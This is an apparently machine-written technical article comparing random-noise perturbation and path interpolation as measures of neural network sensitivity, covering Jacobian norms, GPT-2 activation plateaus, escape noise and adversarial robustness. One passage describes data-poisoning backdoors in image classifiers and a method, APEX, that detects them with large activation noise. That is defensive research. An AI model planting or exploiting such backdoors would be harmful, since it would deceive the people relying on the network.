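# Random perturbation and path interpolation as measures of neural network sensitivity

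## What is measured when a network is probed through its activations?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. The list at a given layer for a given input is the network's *activation* there. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, can replace an activation with a vector of their choosing and run the remaining layers on it. The resulting change in the output measures how sensitive the network is to the replacement. Researchers choose the replacement in two main ways. Some add random noise to the original activation. Others move in small steps from the original activation to the activation of a different input and track the output at each step. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network, even though both appear to measure the same quantity.

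### Activations and patching

Most of the experiments use transformer language models. These models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Colosseum" takes four tokens in one Llama model, according to *PatchLens* by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token gets a vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block contains attention, which lets a token position read from earlier positions but not later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector at that position, and this running sum is called the *residual stream*. An activation in a language model therefore belongs to one layer and one token position. After the last block, an unembedding step turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every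 token in the vocabulary, and a normalisation turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

*Activation patching* means replacing one of these vectors during a run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the standard recipe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting one activation with the saved one, and compares the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". If the output shifts toward Paris, the overwritten activation carried information about which landmark the sentence names. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this to the cruder practice of setting activations to zero, which erases all the facts an activation carries (the text is English, it is a factual statement, the landmark is the Colosseum). Swapping activations between matched prompts changes only what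 differs between them.

The new vector need not come from a real run, and its source affects what the experiment measures. In one experiment, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how a language model's behaviour changes during training, replaced the activation at the second mention of a name with either the activation from a matched prompt with a different name in that position or a random vector of the same length. The random vector shows what the model loses without the original activation, while the matched one adds the effect of the new name. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports a related difference in tracing factual recall, where corrupting the prompt with Gaussian noise pointed more strongly to the early-middle MLP layers than swapping its tokens did.

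The computation after the patch is fixed, so it can be written as a function. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski et al., 2024) defines $F_p(x)$ as the last layer's activation at the last token of prompt $p$ when the activation after the first layer at that token is replaced with $x$. If $a$ is the activation that $p$ itself produces, $F_p(a)$ is the last layer's activation without a patch.

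$F_p$ depends on the prompt as well as the network, because the other token positions still hold the text of $p$ and attention still reads from them. For this reason, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* that a patch at the last token need not have the same effect as changing the prompt. The exception is a pair of equal-length prompts that differ only in their last token. All earlier positions are then identical in both runs, so patching in the second prompt's last-token activation reproduces the second run exactly. The hand-written examples of Janiak and colleagues have this form. Their larger sample consists of 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages, so each path ends with one passage's activation in the other passage's context.

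### The size of the response

The *response* is the distance between the patched result and the ordinary one. The commonest measure is the L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors at a late layer:

$$R(x) = \|F_p(x) - F_p(a)\|_2$$

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, for example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) perturb activations at layer 2 and measure the resulting distance at the second-to-last layer, because the last layer behaves atypically.

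L2 distance counts movement equally in every direction, whether or not the movement changes the prediction. Suppose the late activation moves by a vector $\delta$, and the model's preference for one answer over another changes by $g \cdot \delta$, for some fixed vector $g$. Then $\delta$ and $-\delta$ have the same length but opposite effects, and a $\delta$ at right angles to $g$ has no effect on the preference. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) compared how far a perturbation moved the activations at each layer (measured by cosine, which depends only on the angle) with how much patching that layer changed the outcome. The two measures peaked at different layers. In the two models with the cleanest patching results, they were anti-correlated, so patching tended to change the outcome less at layers where the activations moved further.

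L2 distance also has no natural unit, and its scale varies considerably between base activations, so researchers often normalize it. Janiak and colleagues divide it by the response at the far end of the path. *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) divides the distance to the first endpoint's output by the sum of the distances to both endpoints' outputs. Either way, every curve runs from 0 to 1. This makes curves comparable but hides the size of the change, since a path between two near-synonyms and a path between two unrelated words both end at 1.

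The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the ordinary run, $P$, and those of the patched run, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the original and altered next-token probabilities agree, and it ignores internal changes that don't affect them. But it covers only the next token, while the altered activation may still affect later positions through attention. It also combines all changes in the probabilities into one number, including, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, many that a researcher may not care about. They still recommend it for comparing whole outputs. For a narrow question, such as whether the model favors "Paris" or "Rome", they trust the difference between the two logits most, but they caution that a patch that breaks the model can also shift that difference.

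The shape of a sensitivity curve depends partly on the measure used. For very small changes in the activations, L2 distance generally grows in proportion to the size of the change, while KL divergence grows with its square. A KL curve therefore starts flat in any smooth network, so a flat start alone is not evidence that a network is unusually insensitive to small changes.

The different measures often show the same overall pattern. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got the same results with L2 distance, cosine distance and KL divergence, and in Janiak and colleagues' examples the logit difference followed much the same curve as the L2 distance.

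### Two ways to move an activation

Given the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very", Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, predicts "quiet" as the next word. Its activation after the first layer at "very" is a list of 896 numbers, which we call $a$.

To apply a random perturbation, an experimenter draws 896 numbers from a bell curve and scales the list to length 1 to get a direction $u$. The experimenter then feeds $a + ru$ to the rest of the network, records the response, and repeats the process with other draws and with larger values of $r$.

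To probe along a path, the experimenter changes the last word of the prompt from "very" to "in", which makes "a" the model's top prediction, and saves the new activation $b$. The experimenter then feeds in $a + \alpha(b - a)$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. This pair of prompts comes from Janiak and colleagues, who used 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. The curve of response against $\alpha$ is called a *response profile*.

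Every point on the path is a perturbation of $a$ toward $b$, with length $\alpha\|b-a\|$. If $r$ equals that length, the two methods move equally far from $a$ and differ only in direction. In practice, though, they tend to differ in two separate choices: whether the direction is random or comes from data, and whether the distance is tiny or large.

At tiny distances calculus does most of the work. For a small step $\varepsilon$,

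$$F_p(a + \varepsilon u) \approx F_p(a) + \varepsilon J u,$$

where $J$ is the *Jacobian*, the table of all first derivatives of the output numbers with respect to the input numbers. The L2 response is then about $\varepsilon\|Ju\|_2$. If $u$ is equally likely to point anywhere in $D$ dimensions, the average of $\|Ju\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$ divided by $D$. The square root of that sum, the Frobenius norm, therefore summarises all tiny random perturbations in one number, and nobody has to draw any noise. Shinkle and Heimersheim computed it for the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. With a direction from data the calculation is just as short. Hu and colleagues took the gradient of a model's answer margin (the lead of the correct option's logit over a wrong one's) at the original wording of a question, and multiplied it by the actual difference between that activation and the activation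 for a reworded version.

Measuring the effect of a large perturbation requires running real forward passes. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved GPT-2 small's activations in random directions, far enough to leave the flat zone, or plateau, around a real activation. Janiak and colleagues moved from one real activation to another, often crossing the boundary between two "stable regions".

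| | Tiny distance | Large distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Shinkle and Heimersheim: Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of each MLP | Heimersheim and Mendel: KL divergence as an activation moves in random directions |
| Direction from data | Hu and colleagues: gradient at the original question times the difference to its rewording | Janiak and colleagues: L2 response along a straight path between two prompts' activations |

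A Jacobian norm and a full interpolation path differ in both the direction and the size of the perturbation, so if their results disagree, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference caused the disagreement.

A smaller choice is whether to keep the activation's length fixed. In high dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to $a$, so adding noise makes the vector longer. A straight path between two activations of similar length passes inside the sphere they roughly lie on, so the vector gets shorter in the middle. Many researchers avoid both effects by rotating the activation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use $\cos\theta\, a + \sin\theta\,\|a\|\,u$, where $u$ is a unit vector at right angles to $a$. This keeps the length fixed and expresses distance as an angle $\theta$. A 40° rotation moves the activation a considerable distance, about 0.68 of its own length.

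### Why researchers measure the response

Much of the interest in probing activations comes from the search for *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the language of the text or the gender of the person it describes. The leading hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the few features present. *Superposition* is the further idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. This works as long as few features are active at once, though they still interfere with each other slightly.

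If a network reads information from particular directions in its activations, perturbing the activations along one of them should change the output more than an equally large perturbation in another direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore treat unusually sensitive directions as candidate features. The test is attractive because it needs only an ordinary input to perturb, with no labelled examples of the feature.

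The same reasoning gives a test of *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, which researchers hope are the model's features. Low reconstruction error does not show that they are. A behavioural test is to build an activation from SAE directions and check whether the model responds to perturbations of it as it does to perturbations of a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* and found that their constructed activations lacked the plateaus of real ones.

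A more practical use is *steering*, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. For instance, adding the average activation on Chinese text minus the average on English text pushes the model toward writing Chinese. The strength is hard to choose, because too little does nothing and too much degrades the output. Strength is a distance along a direction, so a response profile in that direction should help in choosing it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They measured speed, the rate at which the later activation moves per unit of movement along the path, and for each token set the strength so that the activation landed at a point of low speed on the Chinese side. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, the steered model's top-ranked token was still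 non-Chinese 6.6% of the time, against 8.2% with the best fixed strength. On Wikipedia text, the kind they had used to tune the fixed strength, the gap was narrower (10.6% against 11.2%), and tuning the fixed strength had already lowered the figure from 17.2%.

The remaining reason to probe activations is to study robustness. Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B 500 multiple-choice questions and six reworded versions of each. The model answered 399 of the originals correctly, but it answered 193 of the 2,394 rewordings of those questions wrongly. A score that combined the answer margin on the original question with two measures of internal movement ranked a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen harmless rewording about 95% of the time, even for questions and kinds of rewording that were not used to fit it. But the margin alone, which requires no perturbation, did so about 87% of the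 time.

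## What does random noise around one activation measure?

Tiny random noise measures the network's average response across all directions, weighted by how often the noise points in each one. Larger noise measures how far an activation can move before the output changes substantially. When the noise is much larger than the original activation, the output depends on the network but hardly on the input.

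### The average response to a tiny step

For a tiny step of length $\varepsilon$ from a base activation $a$ in a random unit direction $u$, the response is about $\varepsilon\|Ju\|_2$. Written out in coordinates, its square is

$$\varepsilon^2\|Ju\|_2^2 = \varepsilon^2\sum_{i,j}(J^\top J)_{ij}\,u_i u_j .$$

Averaging this over many draws requires only the average of each product $u_i u_j$. When $i$ and $j$ differ, that average is zero, because flipping the sign of $u_i$ gives another, equally likely direction. When they are the same, it is $1/D$, because the $D$ squares add up to 1 and all the coordinates are alike. Only the diagonal of $J^\top J$ survives. The diagonal adds up to the squared Frobenius norm of $J$, so

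$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F_p(a+\varepsilon u)-F_p(a)\|_2^2 \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{D}\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) derived a version without the $D$ in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* by adding independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate has expected squared length $D\sigma^2$, so the two factors of $D$ cancel and the mean squared response is $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$. The choice of noise matters when researchers compare models of different widths, because noise with the same $\sigma$ moves an activation of 4,096 numbers about 2.3 times as far as one of 768 numbers.

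Estimating the Frobenius norm of $J$ takes much less computation than computing the whole matrix. The usual method, Hutchinson's estimator, averages the squared length of $Jz$ over several random vectors $z$, computing each $Jz$ in a single pass without building $J$. This is the noise experiment with an infinitely small step. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) used it alongside ordinary small steps to compare two versions of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. Both estimates were lower in every task for the version trained on noisy observations. The paper cautions that such local measurements do not establish global robustness.

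Isotropic noise gives equal weight to directions in which real activations hardly ever vary. To avoid this, researchers often draw the noise with the covariance matrix $S$ of real activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The derivation stays the same except that $S_{ij}$ takes the place of the average of $u_i u_j$. For noise $\delta$ with mean zero and covariance $S$,

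$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \operatorname{tr}(J S J^\top) = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\|Je_k\|_2^2 ,$$

where the $e_k$ are the principal axes of the real activations and $\lambda_k$ is the variance along each axis. A direction now counts in proportion to how much real activations vary along it. Setting $S = \sigma^2 I$ gives the isotropic result again.

In practice the noise often does not have mean zero. Heimersheim and Mendel draw a target $z$ from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$ of real activations, and then step from $a$ toward $z$. The expected squared response to a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of that step is

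$$\varepsilon^2\left[\operatorname{tr}(JSJ^\top) + \|J(\mu-a)\|_2^2\right].$$

The second term is the same for every draw, so a "random direction" of this kind is only partly random. This term comes from the pull toward the average activation, which weakens whatever sets $a$ apart from other activations.

### Two networks with the same average

The Frobenius norm combines the sensitivities of all directions into a single number, and very different networks can share that number. Suppose $D = 100$ and the output also has 100 numbers. Network A's Jacobian has a single non-zero entry, 10, so the network stretches a step along one direction tenfold and does not respond to steps at right angles to it. Network B's Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the network preserves the length of every step. Both Jacobians have a squared Frobenius norm of 100, so both networks have a mean squared response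 of $\varepsilon^2$.

| Response to a random step of length $\varepsilon$ | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared response | $\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon^2$ |
| Standard deviation of the squared response | $1.39\,\varepsilon^2$ | 0 |
| Draws with a response below $0.5\,\varepsilon$ | about 38% | none |
| Draws with a response above $2\,\varepsilon$ | about 4.5% | none |
| Largest possible response | $10\,\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |

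Individual draws easily distinguish the two networks. In B, every draw gives the same response. In A, the response depends on how much of $u$ lies along the one sensitive direction, and in 100 dimensions that component is usually about a tenth of $u$'s length. The spread of responses also determines how many draws an experimenter needs. One draw is enough for B, but A needs about 190 before the standard error falls to 10% of the mean.

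The general rule uses the *singular values* $s_i$ of $J$, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares add up to $\|J\|_F^2$. An effective count of the sensitive directions is the participation ratio, $n = (\sum s_i^2)^2 / \sum s_i^4$, which is 1 for network A and 100 for network B. When $D$ is large,

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(\|Ju\|_2^2\right)}{\left(\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|_2^2\right)^2} \approx 2\left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{D}\right).$$

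In the few measurements available, language models are closer to A. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) tracked the Jacobian of Llama 3.1 8B as it accumulates over the layers and found that its participation ratio falls to about 7, in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. With $n = 7$, the formula gives a standard deviation of about half the mean. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) measured a related quantity, the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It fell to between 1 and 3 in Llama 3.2 3B, though for a modified Jacobian that holds every nonlinearity fixed at its value for the given input.

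With covariance-matched noise, even the average response can distinguish A from B. Suppose the noise has an expected squared length of 1 and half of the variance of real activations lies along A's sensitive direction. The mean squared response is then 50 in A and 1 in B. If only a ten-thousandth of the variance lies along that direction, A's mean squared response is 0.01, far below B's. So changing the noise distribution can reverse which network appears more sensitive.

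An experimenter has to measure the spread at one activation at a time, because pooling over activations can hide it again. One common summary is the average of $J^\top J$ over many inputs. The eigenvalues of this averaged matrix sum to the mean squared Frobenius norm of $J$, and each eigenvalue gives one direction's contribution to that total sensitivity. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) computed the matrix over 8,000 events in a physics model, and *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) uses it to calculate an effective number of directions that matter for a layer. But if every activation has a single sensitive direction, like network A, and that direction differs between activations, the averaged matrix has many moderate eigenvalues and the layer looks like network B.

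Averaging the Jacobians themselves is riskier, since entries with opposite signs cancel. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) construct a family of matrices whose singular values all fall off exponentially, yet whose average has equal singular values. They also computed 768 exact Jacobians in each of four language models, using 96 texts that ranged from Wikipedia articles to recipes. Each Jacobian was taken from the middle block at one token to the last block at the next token. The averaged Jacobian again had singular values unlike those of the individual ones.

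### Near and far from the training data

The Jacobian norm at a single point means little without a comparison, and the comparison between real data and other points has shaped this field. Novak and colleagues made this comparison for images by perturbing the input, which is the activation at layer zero. They trained a 20-layer network on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, measured the Jacobian norm along closed loops through the space of images, and averaged the results over 128 training runs. Some loops passed through three training images, while others were random ellipses, which almost certainly pass nowhere near a real digit.

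The norm stayed uniform along the random ellipses, but on the other loops it dropped sharply near each training image and rose again between images. It rose more when the three images showed different digits than when they showed the same one. The trained networks were therefore least sensitive near their training data.

Part of this drop might come from the choice of output. Novak and colleagues differentiated the class probabilities, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes even when the logits behind it do. Under simplifying assumptions, they showed that the derivative of the correct class's probability $q$ is roughly proportional to $q(1-q)$, which is close to 0 when the network is confident, whether it is right or wrong. Some misclassified images had Jacobian norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. A small norm can therefore reflect confidence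 rather than stability.

Novak and colleagues also counted how often ReLU units switch on or off along the same loops. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on and sets negative ones to zero, so a network built from these units is exactly linear within small regions of its input space, and a new region begins wherever a unit switches. They found fewer switches near the training images as well. Confidence alone can't explain this contrast, because the count does not involve the output probabilities. Where switches are rare, the Jacobian at a point stays accurate over a longer distance, so the count is also relevant to larger perturbations.

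### What changes when the noise is larger

When a perturbation is too large for the Jacobian to be accurate, no single number describes the response, so researchers plot the response against the size of the perturbation. That size needs a reference, such as the length of the activation or the typical distance between two real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024), for instance, perturbed layer 6 activations by lengths of up to 101, somewhat more than the mean distance of 81.59 between two real activations at that layer.

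Averaging curves over draws can mislead, much as averaging the response to tiny steps can. If the output jumps at a different distance in each draw, the average curve rises gradually even though no single curve does. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* avoids this by locating the steepest point of each curve separately. Its experiments moved 1,000 real activations after the first block of GPT-2 small toward covariance-matched random targets. On average, the late-layer L2 distance grew almost linearly for about the first 15 units of perturbation and rose most steeply at about 26 units. The activations have a typical length of about 56, so the small-step approximation held in these directions over roughly a quarter of an activation's length.

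Adding noise to an activation and rotating it also differ more when the noise is large. Let $u$ be a unit vector at right angles to the activation $a$. Adding $ru$ increases the activation's length to $\sqrt{\|a\|^2+r^2}$ and turns it by an angle of $\arctan(r/\|a\|)$. This angle is 45° when $r$ equals the length of $a$, and it stays below 90° however large $r$ becomes. A rotation at constant length can reach 90°, where the result has no component along $a$, and continue to 180°, where the result is $-a$.

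In a transformer such as GPT-2, adding noise and rotating the activation have different effects even at equal angles. Each block rescales the activation to a standard length before processing it, so the first block after the perturbation receives nearly the same input either way. But each block adds its output to the unscaled running sum, and a large addition makes that sum so long that the later blocks' contributions are small in comparison. As the noise added at the last token position grows without limit, the final vector's direction approaches that of $u$, and the influence of the original activation and the rest of the prompt vanishes. A rotation keeps the sum at its usual length, so the later blocks keep their usual influence.

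### A plateau around real activations in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel used larger noise to compare real activations with random ones in a language model. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token sequences from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and perturbed the last token's residual stream after the first block. They started either from an activation the model had produced or from a synthetic one drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. From each starting point, they moved toward other random draws from that distribution, once in a straight line and once by rotation.

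The KL divergence barely changed around real activations until the rotation reached about 40°, but it began to rise immediately around synthetic ones. The perturbations came from the same distribution in both cases, so the difference must come from the starting points.

The flat start of any KL curve is weak evidence by itself. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports that KL divergence gave a step-shaped curve even when the perturbation came right before the unembedding, where no block is left to produce a plateau. The comparison between real and synthetic starting points is less vulnerable to this problem, because any distortion from the KL measure should affect both. In a discussion of the results, Heimersheim reported that the difference between the real and random conditions disappeared when he perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, as one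 would expect if the layers in between produce the difference.

The contrast appears in L2 distance as well as KL divergence. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* recorded how far each starting point had to move before the late-layer L2 distance passed 20, and real activations generally had to move furthest. The L2 curves rise linearly before they steepen, at a rate that varies between perturbations, so the "plateau" in GPT-2 is a region of low sensitivity in which the later activations still move.

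The experiment gives limited evidence about why such regions exist. Heimersheim and Mendel predicted them from a theory of error correction, but conceded that the result may amount to "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution". A synthetic activation has realistic means and covariances, but the model was not trained on anything like it. If that explains the result, the experiment reproduces in a language model what Novak and colleagues had seen with digits, using finite noise instead of derivatives. In a second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel started from a real activation and varied the direction, but they later lost some confidence in the result.

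### Noise in every layer of an image classifier

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) varied the noise from small to overwhelming. Unlike the GPT-2 experiments, their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ after the activation function of every layer at once, and records only the top-scoring class. They ran each image through the network 1,000 times with fresh noise (100 times for the large ImageNet dataset) and counted how often each class scored highest.

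The effect of small noise depends on the image. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, still labelled a typical picture of a horse as a horse in most runs at $\sigma = 0.2$, while the label of an unusual horse switched to "bird" or "airplane" at a lower noise level. Ren and colleagues measure this with the *escape noise*, the smallest $\sigma$ at which the network predicts the original class in no more than half of the runs. Images with low escape noise tended to be ones that networks memorize, meaning that a network classifies them correctly only if they were in its training set. Escape noise can be computed from a single network, while established memorization scores require training many.

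Escape noise also reflected the training data. When Ren and colleagues trained networks with growing shares of randomly assigned labels, the average escape noise fell steadily. Noise in the input image or in the network's weights showed no consistent trend. In another test, they removed all the images of one class and gave its label to a random half of the images from another, so nothing in the images distinguished the two classes. As activation noise increased, predictions moved steadily from one label to the other, which did not happen with input or weight noise.

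Confidence, which complicated the Jacobian norms of Novak and colleagues, seems to matter less for escape noise. During training, average confidence on 5,000 images kept rising while escape noise stayed largely constant. The scale of the activations is a more serious concern. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. The activations in between become ten times as long, so noise of a fixed $\sigma$ has a tenth of its former effect there. A difference in escape noise between two networks may therefore partly reflect the size of their activations. Comparisons between images in the same network are less affected, as are Jacobians with respect to the input, because the network does not set the input's scale.

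Ren and colleagues prove that, in ReLU networks, large enough noise makes the predicted class independent of the image. The activation at each layer is the sum of $\sigma v$, where $v$ depends on the noise and the weights, and a remainder that depends on the image and stays below a fixed bound however large $\sigma$ becomes. The logits split the same way. For a given draw of noise, let $C$ be the bound on the remainder in the logits, and let $\delta$ be the gap between the two highest logits from the noise term alone at $\sigma = 1$. Once $\sigma$ exceeds $2C/\delta$, that draw produces the same class for every image. Over many draws, the class frequencies converge to a distribution that depends on the network and not on the image.

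This distribution can expose a backdoor, which is a hidden rule that makes a network assign a chosen class to any image containing a trigger pattern. An attacker plants it by poisoning training examples. Across five kinds of attack and three pairings of architecture and dataset, networks with a backdoor predicted the attacker's class in the vast majority of runs under large noise, even though no image contained the trigger. Clean networks spread their predictions over many classes. The result was nearly the same for Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, and it held for two activation functions other than ReLU. It was weaker in DeiT, a transformer image classifier, where predictions gathered on the attacker's class as the noise grew but partly dispersed when it grew further.

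## Is an activation that survives random noise robust?

An activation that survives random noise is not necessarily robust. Its survival means that most perturbations of that length leave the output unchanged, which is an average-case property. Worst-case robustness requires that every perturbation of that length leave the output unchanged, including the one an adversary would choose. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an activation can tolerate random perturbations many times longer than the shortest adversarial one that changes the output, because random draws almost never point in the few directions that matter.

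### One flat boundary

Suppose the output changes only when the activation crosses a flat boundary, and the nearest point of that boundary is at distance $h$. The shortest perturbation that changes the output has length $h$ and points straight at the boundary. For noise $ru$, where $u$ is a random unit direction in $D$ dimensions, only the component of $u$ toward the boundary counts. As in the calculation for tiny steps, that component has mean zero and mean square $1/D$, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{D}$. A draw that lies one standard deviation toward the boundary therefore reaches it at

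$$r = h\sqrt{D}.$$

In GPT-2 small, $D = 768$ and $\sqrt{D}$ is 27.7. Two real activations at layer 6 are about 82 units apart on average, so a boundary halfway between them is about 40 units from each. For the component of random noise toward that boundary to have a standard deviation of 40 units, the noise must be about 1,100 units long (40 × 27.7), which is more than 13 times the distance between the two activations.

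The share of draws that cross the boundary is roughly $1-\Phi(h\sqrt{D}/r)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 16% for noise of length 1,100 and 2% for noise half as long. At a length of 80, about as long as the whole path from one activation to the other, the exact probability is below one in $10^{49}$. An experimenter could draw a million such perturbations and see no change, even though a step half as long in the right direction would cross the boundary. However long the noise is, the share stays below one half, because half of all directions point away from the boundary.

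### Many boundaries, curved boundaries and uneven noise

GPT-2 small does not match this calculation, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. In the experiments with covariance-matched noise after the model's first block, the response rose most steeply at about 26 units. With isotropic noise, a single flat boundary would produce that result only if it lay within one unit of the activation.

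The number of boundaries is one possible explanation, since a language model can switch to any of thousands of other tokens, but adding flat boundaries reduces the length at which draws cross one surprisingly little. With 1,000 boundaries, all 40 units away and facing in unrelated directions, half of all draws cross at least one by a length of about 350. With 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, that length is about 265. It would take on the order of $10^{49}$ boundaries for half the draws to cross by a length of 80.

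The boundary's curvature matters more. Suppose the boundary is not a plane but a sphere of radius 1,000 that encloses the activation, with its nearest point still 40 units away. The sphere is almost flat near that point. But a direction parallel to the plane, which would never have crossed the plane, meets the sphere after 280 units, so half of all draws have crossed by then. A boundary that bends away from the activation makes crossings rarer, and most directions may never meet it.

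The noise may also have more variance in some directions than in others. Suppose a share $s$ of its variance lies along the direction to a flat boundary at distance $h$. A draw whose component in that direction is one standard deviation reaches the boundary at length $r = h/\sqrt{s}$. Isotropic noise has $s = 1/768$, which gives the earlier figure of 1,100. Covariance-matched noise would need a length of about 126 if a tenth of its variance lay along that direction, and 4,000 if only a ten-thousandth did.

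Many networks also have *massive activations*, a handful of coordinates that are orders of magnitude larger than the others and hardly vary between inputs. They can dominate an activation's length but add little to its variance, so noise that is small relative to the full length can swamp the remaining coordinates. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these coordinates also protect the network. A ReLU unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches at a flat boundary whose distance from the activation $x$ is $|w^\top x + b|/\|w\|$, and they prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a large enough coordinate pushes $x$ away from all such boundaries in a layer.

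In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest coordinates to zero reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under an adversarial attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random coordinates reduced it only to 57%. Zeroing the largest coordinates also cut ordinary accuracy from 63% to 26%, so general damage to the model may explain part of the loss of robustness.

### Random and adversarial noise in image classifiers

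The $\sqrt{D}$ relation comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) related random to worst-case noise for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the relation to curved boundaries and added an intermediate case, *semi-random* noise. They draw a random $m$-dimensional subspace and search inside it for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The search is along a random line when $m = 1$ and is an unrestricted adversarial attack when $m = D$.

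If a flat boundary is a distance $h$ away in a $D$-dimensional space, the shortest perturbation that reaches it within a random $m$-dimensional subspace is about $h\sqrt{D/m}$ long. An adversary limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the worst case. For a single random line, the formula gives only a rough scale, because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it much farther away.

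For curved boundaries, the proof requires small curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. For a single random direction, the ball's radius must be at least $5D$ times the distance to the boundary, or 3,840 times that distance in GPT-2 small. The sphere in the example above has a radius only 25 times the distance, so the theorem does not cover it, and the flat estimate was about four times too large.

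They tested the formula on four image classifiers, using 1,000 images for each. The ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. This is good evidence for $\sqrt{D/m}$ in those subspaces, but weaker evidence for $\sqrt{D}$ along a single random line, because even a hundredth of the dimensions of an ImageNet picture is about 1,500 directions. For purely random noise they show one example, a picture of a cauliflower that a network labels as an artichoke once the noise is plainly visible.

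More recent measurements show that the boundary is close in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed each label. They then searched for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 0.25 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary network from 95% to 2% along the first direction, and to 10% along the tenth.

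A single flat boundary cannot produce this result, because the first direction would point straight at it and every direction at right angles to the first would run parallel to it and never cross. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the 50 they had found, and the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they included more dimensions. However, they reported only crossings at valid pixel values, which for the ordinary network left as few as 40% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. Leaving out the other directions probably makes the boundary look closer than it is.

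A sensitive subspace makes random noise more effective. Suppose the boundary lies at about distance $h$ in every direction within an $m$-dimensional subspace of the $D$-dimensional input space. Noise of length $r$ has a component of about $r\sqrt{m/D}$ in that subspace, so it reaches the boundary at $r \approx h\sqrt{D/m}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, $D = 3{,}072$. With $m = 50$, the noise has to be about 8 times as long as the worst-case perturbation, compared with 55 times for a single flat boundary. The search stopped at 50 directions, so the real subspace may be larger.

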